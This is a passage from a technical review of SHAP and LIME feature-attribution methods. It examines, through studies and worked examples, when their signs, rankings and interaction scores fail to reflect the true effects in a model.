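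Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods, and SHAP came closest to the true contributions. On three real tabular data sets, with models whose terms they knew, its average error was at most 0.003 (measured by the angle between the true and estimated contributions, where 0 is perfect). LIME's errors on the same data ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. But on the synthetic models, SHAP's error grew with the number of features, interactions and features per interaction. They concluded that all the methods eventually fail, and that ordinary neural networks would probably be harder still because they have more interactions than the test models.

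Much of that growth may not come from Shapley's rule itself. When a group of features interact only with one another, their exact interventional attributions always sum to the correct total for the group, because attributions are additive across the model's terms. Errors in such totals must therefore come from the software's approximations, which become harder as the number of features grows. These totals do not test how the rule divides credit for an interaction within the group.

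### Features that logic calls irrelevant

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argued that Shapley values are themselves a flawed measure of importance and that the SHAP software approximates them poorly. They compared SHAP's rankings with those from exact Shapley values, using classifiers simple enough to allow the full calculation, and the two almost never matched. The exact values also conflicted with a definition of relevance from formal logic.

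They call a set of features sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at the case's own values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is 1.5 if $x_2=1$ and −0.5 if $x_2=0$. All four combinations are equally likely, so the baseline, which is the average output, is 0.75. The paper explains the case where both features equal 1, and the same arithmetic gives the other three rows.

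| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | $x_1$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | $x_1$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.75 | both |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | both |

In the top row, $x_1=1$ guarantees the output by itself, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Yet $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero, and $x_2$ gets all of the attribution. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If it comes after $x_2$, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

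Shapley values can misrank features in several kinds of function. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading rankings for publicly available classifiers. Létoffé and colleagues add examples with continuous features and outputs, including a function without jumps.

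The mathematics is correct, but it refutes Shapley values only if one accepts relevance as the standard. A feature can receive attribution for shifting the expected output while other features are still unknown, and in the top row learning $x_2$ first raises that expectation from 0.75 to 1.25. A feature is relevant only if it helps guarantee the output. The fever-and-cough model has the same conflict. For a patient with a fever and no cough, the absence of a cough guarantees an output of 0, so the fever is irrelevant, but its attribution is +10.

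Relevance also depends little on the size of a feature's effect. If the outputs in the bottom two rows were 1.01 and 0.99, $x_1$ would still be the only relevant feature in the top row, although changing it would barely change the output. Létoffé and colleagues regard this as an advantage for classifiers, whose classes may have no numerical values. For numerical outputs, they let the user set a threshold below which a change doesn't count.

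The objection is strongest against people who read an attribution of zero as "this feature does not matter here". In the top row, switching $x_1$ alone changes the output from 1 to 1.5, and switching $x_2$ alone changes nothing, so the Shapley order is backwards for anyone deciding which feature to change. The global ranking is easier to defend. Mean absolute attribution is 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Although $x_1$ is relevant in all four cases and $x_2$ in only two, $x_2$ changes the output by two points whenever $x_1=0$, which is more than $x_1$ ever changes it.

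As a remedy, Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but replace the value function with one that equals 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for others. In the top row, $x_1$ then scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few features. Average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation between the two methods. The low scores confirm that the choice of standard matters in practice, but they aren't evidence that either standard is better.

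### When two ranks can be told apart

Even if an analyst accepts the definition of importance, the ranking may change when the software runs again. SHAP programs usually approximate attributions by sampling groups of features, then average them over a limited number of cases to get global importance. Both steps add random error.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapt a test for whether the feature in first place really belongs there. When its closest rival is the feature in second place, the test reduces to a familiar comparison of two averages. The order is secure at error rate $\alpha$ if

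$$\frac{\hat I_i-\hat I_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2/n_i+s_j^2/n_j}}>z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\hat I_i$ and $\hat I_j$ are the two estimated importances, $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are the variances of the individual scores behind them, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of scores. For an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1.96. If the test succeeds, the analyst can go on to second place, then third, and stop at the first failure. With the same number of scores for both features, the number needed is about

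$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat I_i-\hat I_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2).$$

In the two-feature linear model, about 29 cases are enough to separate importances of 1.60 and 2.39. If the standard deviation of $x_2$ were 2.1 instead of 3, its importance would be 1.68, and separating the two would take about 1,840 cases. These figures are minimums, because with exactly that many cases, chance would leave the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because the calculation uses the square of the gap. The lower ranks in a long bar chart are therefore usually the least certain, since their bars are often nearly equal.

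Goldwasser and Hooker applied their test to neural networks trained on five data sets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 repetitions per input. One set held 1,000 German credit records with 20 features. For more than a quarter of the inputs from that set, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at an error rate of 5 per cent. For the median input, they could confirm only first place. These rankings compared features within single predictions, and the uncertainty came from the software's sampling, so more computing can reduce it. Their algorithms direct the extra sampling to the pairs of features whose order is still in doubt.

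More sampling cannot correct errors in the model itself. If the aim is to learn how features relate to the outcome in the population, fitting the model to limited data adds error that the test above does not account for. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides what it describes as the first valid confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP in this setting. The intervals are for the importance a feature would have if the model gave the true average outcome for every combination of feature values.

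When attributions are computed from a fitted model and their absolute values are averaged, errors in the model carry over into the average. An ordinary margin of error would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grew, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated attributions and one for errors in the estimated outcomes, so that small errors in either largely cancel.

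The absolute value also causes difficulty because it has a sharp corner at zero, where the corrections break down, and many features have attributions at or near zero for part of the population. The method therefore replaces $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(b|u|)$, which is rounded at zero and almost equal to $|u|$ elsewhere. As the sample grows, $b$ increases fast enough for the rounding to stop mattering but slowly enough to keep the corrections valid. The resulting interval has the usual form, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error.

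When a feature has no influence, its estimated standard error shrinks towards zero and the usual argument that the interval is valid no longer applies. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. Their intervals also cover only one feature at a time. To establish that one feature outranks another, an analyst would need an interval for the difference between the two importances, and its width depends on how the two estimates vary together.

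## How often is the direction wrong in simulations where the truth is known?

Reading the sign of each attribution as the direction of the effect gives the wrong direction about half the time. Looking at how the attribution changes when the feature changes usually gives the right one, though this also fails in some data sets. Both results come from Ragodos and colleagues, who released their study in 2024 and have since revised it with new simulations and a new measure of direction.

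### What the survey counted

Ragodos and colleagues extended their survey of business papers from 150 to 181 for the revision. The share that drew conclusions about the data barely changed, at 42.5 per cent. It was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the other 125. Three-quarters of the papers made claims about direction, and nearly all made claims about strength.

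The 42.5 per cent is the share of papers that Ragodos and colleagues, with a language model as a second reader, flagged for treating attributions as evidence about real outcomes instead of predictions. It does not measure how often the signs were wrong. Writing "X is associated with higher Y" could be enough to get a paper flagged, even if the statement was true and the paper had read the colours of a dot plot correctly. A paper that mistook the sign of every attribution for a slope could go unflagged if it discussed only predictions. The survey shows that researchers often use these tools to learn about the world, but only simulations can show how often they would be misled.

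### Signs and ranks in single predictions

In the 2024 simulations, Ragodos and colleagues compared the attributions for each prediction with the true effects. They used three measures:

- Sign agreement is the share of attributions that have the same sign as the true effect.
- Rank agreement is the correlation, within one prediction, between the order of the attributions and the order of the true effects.
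- Top-feature overlap is the share of the features with the largest true effects that are also among those with the largest attributions.

Overlap uses absolute sizes, but the formula for rank agreement uses signed values, so a strongly harmful feature goes at the bottom of the true order instead of near the top.

The neural network reached an accuracy of 0.86 on the simulated loan applications using ten features, but SHAP did no better than random numbers on sign and rank. In a further 100 data sets with randomly chosen linear rules, mean sign agreement was below 0.5 when there were more than 20 features.

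A perfect model with exact attributions would have scored about the same, so this score is not evidence of a serious failure in the network or the software.

### What a perfect explanation would score

For sign agreement, this follows from the linear formula, which gives a symmetric feature the wrong sign in half of cases. Signs assigned at random would also be right half the time. If all ten loan features were symmetric and independent, then even if the Shapley values were calculated correctly, about one applicant in six would have at least seven wrong signs.

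For a similar reason, the expected rank agreement is zero, which is also what random numbers would give. Take the model $2x_1-x_2$ again, with both means at 0. At the input (1, 1) the attributions are +2 and −1, in the same order as the slopes, but at (−1, −1) they are −2 and +1, in the reverse order. When the features are jointly symmetric about their means, every case has an equally likely mirror image in which all the attributions change sign, so the two rank correlations are equal and opposite and cancel in the average.

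The tie with random numbers was expected, because a flawless network and flawless software would have tied too. So we can't use the tie to determine whether the network had learned the wrong rule or the software had approximated the attributions badly.

Skewed features can produce sign-agreement scores below 0.5, which symmetry doesn't explain. A model with many features may also ignore the weak ones. Their attributions are then exactly zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative effect. If one attribution in ten were zero and the rest had the right sign half the time, sign agreement would be 0.45.

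Using absolute values would make the rank measure fairer, but a single prediction would still be an unreliable guide to the order of importance. In the earlier example of $2x_1-x_2$, the less important feature ranks first in 37 per cent of cases, when the other happens to lie close to its mean. Averaging removes most of this chance variation. With 50 cases, the mean absolute attributions put the two features in the wrong order less than 1 per cent of the time. Rankings from single predictions can therefore be wrong even when global importance ranks the features correctly for the same model and data.

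### Measuring the change instead

The revision drops the comparison of signs. Ragodos and colleagues now raise or lower one feature of a case, compute the attribution again, and ask whether it moved in the same direction as the true outcome. For feature $i$ and a change of $\delta$, the two quantities are

$$\Delta\phi_i=\phi_i(x\text{ with }x_i+\delta)-\phi_i(x),\qquad \Delta Y_i=g(x\text{ with }x_i+\delta)-g(x),$$

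where $g$ is the data-generating function. The direction score is the share of cases and changes in which $\Delta\phi_i$ and $\Delta Y_i$ have the same sign. If the true change is negligible, the attribution passes as long as it barely moves either.

The case (−1, −3), which had both signs reversed in the two-feature model, passes this test:

| Feature | True slope | Attribution | Attribution after a one-unit rise | Change | Does the sign match the slope? | Does the change match the slope? |
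|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | no | yes |
| $x_2$ | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 | no | yes |

The mean drops out of the subtraction, as it does when one compares two dots in a row of the dot plot. This works for curved effects as well, as long as the features do not interact. If the function is a sum of separate terms $g_i(x_i)$, the interventional attribution of feature $i$ is its term minus the term's average, and so

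$$\Delta\phi_i=g_i(x_i+\delta)-g_i(x_i),$$

which is exactly the change in the output. Exact attributions from the true function would score 1. This measure can therefore detect errors in the model or the software, because a perfect explanation no longer looks like a random one.

The new simulations use 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, with little noise. The data sets vary in the number of features (10, 20 or 30), squared terms (0, 5 or 10) and interactions (0, 5 or 10), and in the strength of correlation between one pair of features (three levels). For each data set, Ragodos and colleagues tuned several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and explained the best one. They averaged the direction scores of only the five features with the largest explanation values, so the results provide little evidence about weak features.

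Direction scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. The 2024 result was at chance level, but most of the difference must come from the change of measure, since the old one would give any exact attribution of a symmetric feature with a steady effect only about half the maximum score. The number of features made almost no difference, although it was associated with less accurate signs in the earlier simulations.

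The average hides some bad cases in the long lower tail of the scores, and an analyst with real data has no direct way to tell whether their data set is one of them. Ragodos and colleagues give these cases the most weight and conclude that neither tool reliably recovers the direction or relative strength of true effects. That seems right as a warning against using SHAP to confirm a hypothesis, but it is a different complaint from the one in 2024. Reading direction from the sign of an attribution is a mistake in every data set, whereas reading it from the change in the attribution works in most.

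This method also takes a lot of computation to find a direction. Each model needed 700 explanations, seven for each of 100 cases (the original and six altered copies), and the SHAP calculations took about four weeks on a large server. Anyone who can change a feature and explain the new prediction can instead compare the two predictions, which gives the fitted model's direction without any attributions. The scores matter more for people who read dot plots, because they also infer direction from how attributions vary with a feature's value, though they compare different people instead of altered copies of the same person.

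### Why LIME's numbers mean something else

LIME explains a prediction by sampling inputs near the case, running the model on them and fitting a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients approximate local slopes, so their signs, unlike the signs of Shapley attributions, should indicate the direction of each variable's effect.

Ragodos and colleagues prove that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model under ideal conditions. The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose the model is $\beta x$ and LIME samples points $x_1,\dots,x_N$, giving nearer points larger weights $w_n$. Its regression includes a penalty that pulls the coefficient towards zero, and the result is

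$$\hat u=\beta\,\frac{\sum_n w_nx_n^2}{\sum_n w_nx_n^2+1}.$$

The estimate is 90 per cent of the true slope when the sum is 9 and 99 per cent when the sum is 99. It has the right sign even with few samples, and it approaches $\beta$ as the number of samples increases, because the sum grows while the penalty stays fixed.

LIME's software normally sorts numerical features into bins before the regression, but the ideal conditions leave this step out. Binning discards information about how the model responds within each bin. Real models are also nonlinear, so the slope depends on how large a neighbourhood LIME samples.

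LIME's mean direction score in the 81 data sets was at least 0.9 for every step size except the largest, but the lower tail reached about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. SHAP had a shorter lower tail on direction and a longer one on ranking. The comparison slightly favours SHAP, because it got a new explanation after each change, while LIME had to extrapolate from its original coefficient. When Ragodos and colleagues raised the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000 and greatly widened the neighbourhood, LIME's ranking improved but its direction got worse. The worse direction is plausible, since a line fitted to a wide region can miss the local slope.

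The two sets of simulations favor different methods, but they therefore do not contradict each other. LIME is better for anyone who will read the signs, because it at least estimates a slope. SHAP did better when the simulations tested how its attributions change.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) also tested five explanation methods against known answers, using a benchmark of controlled data. Correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and LIME deteriorated most as the number of features grew. They recommend repeating such tests with several random seeds. Their reported results concern explanation quality in general, so they are better evidence of which causes of poor explanations matter most than of how often the sign is wrong.

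### Is the model wrong, or the explanation?

When an attribution misrepresents the data-generating function, the fault may lie in what the model learned or in how the software explained it. Write $\phi(g)$ for the exact attribution under the true function, $\phi(f)$ for the exact attribution under the fitted model, and $\hat\phi(f)$ for the number that the software reports. Then

$$\hat\phi(f)-\phi(g)=\underbrace{\hat\phi(f)-\phi(f)}_{\text{explainer error}}+\underbrace{\phi(f)-\phi(g)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

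Neither error term includes the difference between an attribution and a slope. Because that difference remains when both errors are zero, the 2024 sign test could not detect either error.

Under the true rule, being married slightly helps John, but its attribution was negative. Someone with access to the network could investigate why by changing his record to unmarried and running it again. If his predicted chance of approval rose, the network would have learned the wrong direction for him. If it fell, the network would have the right direction, and the negative attribution would have to come from the software's approximation or from the way Shapley's rule averages over interactions inside the network.

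Two results from the revision suggest that the fitted model is a larger source of error than SHAP. First, Ragodos and colleagues enlarged SHAP's background sample from 500 cases to 2,000, and neither its direction scores nor its ranking scores changed significantly. This rules out one source of explainer error, though the software makes other approximations. Second, the ranking score fell to about 0.5 in the worst data sets. The study defines the true ranking by applying SHAP to the data-generating function itself and ordering the features by mean absolute attribution. Since both rankings come from SHAP, the score mainly tests whether the fitted model and the true function rely on the same features, not whether SHAP is a good measure of importance.

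SHAP's direction score was higher for more accurate models. For each data set, Ragodos and colleagues trained twelve boosted-tree models, three in each of four bands of five percentage points between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy. The score rose by an average of 0.104 from one band to the next. If the trend is steady, the lowest and highest bands differ by about 0.3, which is large for a score that cannot exceed 1.

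They conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. It was necessary in their simulations, where noise was low and a poor score meant that the model had missed part of the rule, but it isn't always. If chance reversed 30 per cent of the outcomes, the true rule would be only 70 per cent accurate, yet all its directions would be correct. It would be better to compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible on the data, but with real data nobody knows that maximum.

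### Equally accurate models with different explanations

High accuracy isn't enough to get the direction right, because very different models can predict equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

At the strongest of the simulations' three correlation settings, one feature is an exact copy of another. Suppose the true coefficients of the pair are +0.8 and −0.3. Because the two features always have the same value, only the sum of their coefficients, +0.5, can be estimated from the data. A model with coefficients of +0.25 and +0.25 makes identical predictions but has the wrong direction for the second feature, and neither more data nor a better version of SHAP could expose the mistake. A third of the 81 data sets had such a copy, which must account for some of the failures. Exact duplicates are rare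 in real data, but near-duplicates are common and cause much the same problem when data are limited.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) shows that the mistake can also arise when no feature is a copy of another. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, and a third feature is a noisy version of the same sum. The third feature correlates more strongly with the outcome than $x_1$ or $x_2$ does, so a boosted-tree model splits on it first, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be enough for the best possible predictions. A model that relied mostly on the third feature could be accurate but respond only weakly to $x_1$, whose true slope is +1, and SHAP would reflect that weak response rather than the true slope.

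De Marchi and colleagues argue that explaining one fitted model cannot solve this problem. Most methods replace a feature's values and measure how much the model's output changes or its accuracy falls. If the model uses the feature, accuracy will fall whether or not the feature belongs to the true rule. They propose retraining the model without the feature, so that other features can take over its role. If accuracy does not fall, the feature was not needed. Their method does this for many random subsets of features and averages the losses in accuracy among the most accurate models.

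They compared the new method with SHAP on six simulated data sets. In three of them they measured the angle in radians between the estimated importances and the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match and about 1.57 is a right angle. SHAP's errors were 1.03, 0.45 and 1.33, and the new method's were 0.06, 0.28 and 0.44. In a simulation where one variable acted through another, SHAP gave 30 per cent of the total importance to features outside the true rule, and the new method gave them none. The new method required far more computing than SHAP. These tests measure importance rather than direction, and they count any credit to a proxy as a mistake, but they show how much can go wrong in the model before anyone explains it.

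Ragodos and colleagues measured how much feature rankings differ between models. For each of their 81 data sets, they took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP value. A feature's highest and lowest ranks typically differed by about a tenth of the number of features, but some differed by much more. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

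An analyst can compute this disagreement without knowing the truth, so it might serve as a warning. To find out, Ragodos and colleagues correlated the agreement among the ten models with the scores against the true function:

| Method | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | importance rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
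| LIME | importance rankings | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If good models rank the features alike, the ranking is probably close to the true one. Agreement is much less informative about direction. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in SHAP's direction scores, and agreement on importance predicted those scores no better than agreement on predictions did. This is unsurprising because mean absolute values have no signs, so two models could agree on every rank and still disagree about which way a feature acts. Comparing the models' slopes would be a more direct check, but the study did not include one.

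The study is inconsistent about whether averaging the explanations of the ten models helps. According to the main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction scores, but according to the appendix, it significantly lowered them. In both accounts, the long lower tail of scores remained.

Even when models agree, they could all share the same error. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't justify a claim about the phenomenon behind the data. It can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs other evidence. Ragodos and colleagues agree and cite Zhang and Luo's 2023 study of restaurant survival as an example. That study used SHAP to find features that might matter, then a separate method, causal forests, to estimate their effects.

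## What happens when an effect bends, reverses or depends on another feature?

In a linear model, each feature has one slope, which equals a case's attribution divided by the difference between the feature's value and its mean. When an effect curves or depends on another feature, the slope differs from case to case, and a case's attribution no longer determines it.

### A curve with no overall direction

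Suppose a model outputs $x^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The baseline, which is the average output, is 1. Since $x$ is the only feature, it receives the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline, so its attribution is $\phi=x^2-1$, while the slope of the model is $2x$.

| $x$ | Output | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | +3 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +1 |
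| 2 | 4 | +3 | +4 |

The first and last cases have the same attribution but opposite slopes. In the middle case the attribution is negative although the output is rising. Body temperature could behave like this in a model of mortality, since very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. Both would get a large positive attribution, so a doctor could not tell from the attribution alone whether to warm or cool the patient.

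If $x$ is normally distributed, the attribution has the same sign as the slope in half of cases, as in a linear model. The feature's global importance is

$$\mathbb{E}|x^2-1|=\frac{4e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.97,$$

while a linear feature with a slope of 1 and the same spread has an importance of 0.80. The curved feature therefore ranks higher, yet its average slope is zero. It matters a great deal and has no overall direction.

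The plots show this effect better than the bar chart does. In the dot plot, the blue and red dots both lie on the right and the dots for middle values lie on the left, so a careful reader will see that the effect has no single direction. A scatter plot of attribution against value shows the whole U shape. Because nothing interacts with $x$, the difference between two attributions still equals the difference between the two outputs.

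### An effect that depends on another feature

Now let the output be $x_1x_2$, where the two features are independent and both have a mean of 0. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected output is $x_1$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is 0. The same goes for $x_2$, and the baseline is 0 as well. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds nothing, and whichever comes second adds the full $x_1x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives

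$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\frac{x_1x_2}{2}.$$

For the model $x_1x_2$, the output at (1, −2) is −2 and both attributions are −1. The slope of $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is −2, so raising $x_1$ would lower the output. The slope of $x_2$ is the value of $x_1$, which is +1, so raising $x_2$ would increase it. Yet the two features have identical attributions at every point. With normal features of variance 1, each has an importance of about 0.32, the same as a linear feature with a slope of 0.4, but an average slope of zero.

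Ragodos and colleagues found in simulations that they could judge the direction of a feature's effect more reliably by changing the feature, explaining the new prediction and seeing which way the attribution moved. In this example, that method gives the right sign but half the right size. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 takes the output from −2 to −4, but the attribution of $x_1$ only from −1 to −2, because the other half of the change is attributed to $x_2$.

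Even the sign can be wrong if the means are not zero. When $x_1$ comes first, it changes the expected output by $(x_1-\mu_1)\mu_2$. When it comes second, it changes it by $(x_1-\mu_1)x_2$. The average is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2).$$

This formula reproduces the fever-and-cough table, where the output is 80 times the product of two yes-or-no features with means of ½. For a patient with a fever and no cough, it gives 80 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 10. As $x_1$ rises, its attribution changes at a rate of $\frac12(x_2+\mu_2)$, which is halfway between the model's slope for this case, $x_2$, and its slope when $x_2$ is at its mean, $\mu_2$. If those slopes have opposite signs and the slope at the mean is larger in size, the attribution moves in the opposite direction to the model's output for this case.

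For example, let $x_1$ have a mean of 0 and $x_2$ a mean of 3, and take a case with $x_2=-1$:

| $x_1$ | Output | Attribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | −3 | +3 |

The output falls by 1 and the attribution rises by 1. For example, $x_1$ could be the dose of a drug that helps most patients and harms a few. For a patient the drug harms, the attribution rises with the dose because it partly reflects the benefit to everyone else. This happens without any software error, and can happen even if the model is perfect. Two-thirds of the data sets that Ragodos and colleagues simulated for their revised study contained interactions, so reversals like this one may explain some of the low direction scores.

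Interactions also make the plots harder to read. In the zero-mean example, the row for $x_1$ in the dot plot has red and blue dots at both ends, because a high value of $x_1$ raises or lowers the prediction depending on $x_2$. Most models use many features, so a reader may not know which one changes the effect of $x_1$.

### Opposite orders of importance and direction

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a curve like the one above in *$\phi$-Table* to prove that features can have one order by importance and the opposite order by strength of direction. Their model is

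$$f(x_1,x_2)=a\,(x_1^2-1)+c\,x_2,$$

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the distribution of $x_1$ is symmetric. The two terms do not interact, so each feature's attribution is its own term, and the importances are $|a|\,\mathbb{E}|x_1^2-1|$ and $|c|\,\mathbb{E}|x_2|$. If $a$ is large enough compared with $c$, then $x_1$ ranks first. For normal features, it only has to be more than about 0.82 times as large.

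The proof measures direction by the coefficients of the linear function that best approximates the model's output, in the sense of least squares. For independent features with variance 1, each coefficient is the average product of the feature and the output. For $x_1$ this is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1f]=a\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^3]-a\,\mathbb{E}[x_1]+c\,\mathbb{E}[x_1]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0,$$

since the mean is zero and the cubes of a symmetric feature cancel. For $x_2$ the coefficient is $c$. The more important feature therefore has no linear direction at all, and the less important one has a clear direction.

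If $x_1$ were skewed rather than symmetric, its coefficient would be $a\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^3]$. If $a$ is positive, the same curve would have a positive overall direction in a population with a few very high values and a negative direction in one with a few very low values. The overall direction of a curved effect therefore depends partly on the population, as importance does.

The paper's simulation mixed linear features with other kinds. Kim and colleagues calculated exact attributions from the known response function, so neither a badly fitted model nor an approximation could have affected the result. The rank correlation between importance and the size of the linear coefficients averaged 0.46 but varied widely between repetitions. Of the features that ranked high enough for selection, 56 per cent had no clear direction. That percentage is weak evidence of how common such features are in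 practice, because six of the eight simulated features were curved, interacting, redundant or irrelevant by design.

The signs for the truly linear features were always correct, but they came from a regression on the model's output. The SHAP attributions were used only to choose the features.

### Signs inside an interaction

Many models, especially those made of decision trees, contain thresholds. For example, risk may be high only if a patient is young and has had several previous admissions. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) study rules of this kind in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*. A random forest averages many decision trees. In their setting, the expected outcome is a weighted sum of conditions, and each condition holds only if every feature in it is on the required side of a threshold. A feature's sign records whether the condition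 requires a low or high value. The sign differs from a slope because a condition that requires low values may raise or lower the outcome.

Vuk and colleagues state that SHAP values cannot recover a feature's sign within an interaction. They give no proof, but a small example shows why. SHAP software can compute an interaction score for a pair of features, which measures what the two contribute together beyond their separate contributions:

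$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset).$$

Two different rules can produce the same scores. The first rule outputs 1 if both features are low and 0 otherwise, while the second outputs 1 if both are high and 0 otherwise. Each feature is low half the time, independently of the other. When both features are low, the first rule gives a score of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the second gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The scores also agree for every other combination. Under either rule, the score is a product with one factor for each feature. Swapping "low" for "high" reverses the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same.

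The ordinary attributions do differ between these rules. In the case with two low values, each feature gets +0.375 under the first rule and −0.125 under the second. So the statement holds for interaction scores, but someone who also had the attributions could tell the rules apart.

The alternative method takes the signs from the trees. Each branch sends cases to the low or high side of a threshold, so a case's path through a tree is a list of features with signs. If a condition requires two low values, then once a case is on the high side of the first feature, splitting on the second doesn't improve the prediction. The combination "low and low" therefore appears on more paths than "low and high". The method selects combinations that are common both across the forest and on the paths of the case being explained. Vuk and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, it finds exactly the conditions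 that hold for that case, with the right signs. The proof assumes that the features are independent and evenly distributed, and that no feature appears in more than one condition.

They also compared the method with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, on simulated data with 20 features. They counted a TreeSHAP interaction as correct if it involved the right features, whatever their signs, but TreeSHAP still failed to identify the conditions that held for a given case. For pairs of features, the formula above explains why. In these simulations, each feature in a pair met its requirement about 71 per cent of the time. The exact score under the true rule is then 0.09 when the condition holds, −0.21 when one feature fails and 0.50 when both fail, so it is smallest in size when the condition holds. The score is large when both features fail because either failure alone would have made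 the condition false, and this overlap counts as a strong interaction. The comparison therefore mainly shows that a Shapley interaction score does not measure whether a condition holds, which more data or a better forest would not change.

### Credit from somewhere else in the model

Attributions can also go to features that have no effect near the case at all. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, prove that this happens even with exact calculations and independent features. One of their examples is a model that switches between two linear formulas:

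$$f(x)=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0,\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0.\end{cases}$$

For a case with a negative $x_6$, the model ignores $x_3$, and a small change to $x_3$ would leave the output as it was. But the part of the model that contains $x_3$ is a product of $a_3x_3$ and a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 when $x_6$ is positive. The formula for products therefore applies, and the attribution is

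$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\,P(x_6>0)\;a_3\,(x_3-\mu_3).$$

This is zero only if $x_3$ is at its mean. The credit comes from orderings in which $x_3$ is added before $x_6$, when the other formula might still apply.

The credit can be large enough to change the ranking. Suppose every coefficient is 1, every feature has a mean of 0, and $x_6$ is positive half the time. A feature in the active formula then gets an attribution of three-quarters of its value, and one in the inactive formula gets a quarter. If $x_1=0.2$ and $x_3=0.9$, the attributions are 0.15 and 0.225, so $x_3$ outranks $x_1$ even though only $x_1$ is in the active formula.

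The theorem extends this to any model made of linear formulas on separate box-shaped regions. A feature's attribution is the sum of one term for every region, including those that do not contain the case. Amoukou and Brunel argue that neural networks have the same problem, since common types are also linear in pieces. However, the proof assumes box-shaped regions, and the boundaries between a network's pieces are usually slanted.

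They also tested how often local Shapley values ranked the active features first. In the switching model, the score was 41 per cent, against 97 per cent for their own method. That gap seems too wide, because by the formulas above exact attributions would score about 80 per cent in that test. The theorem is therefore better evidence than the experiment. Whether credit given to inactive features counts as an error depends on the question being asked, as it did with the logical definition of relevance.

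As an alternative, Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases for which the same features matter, then measuring how much the model's error grows in each group without a given feature. This does not recover the direction of an effect. They point out that the method can fail for a model that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. The effect of $x_2$ reverses between the two groups, but the squared errors are identical, so the method can't separate them. They suggest adding the signed errors to the information used for grouping.

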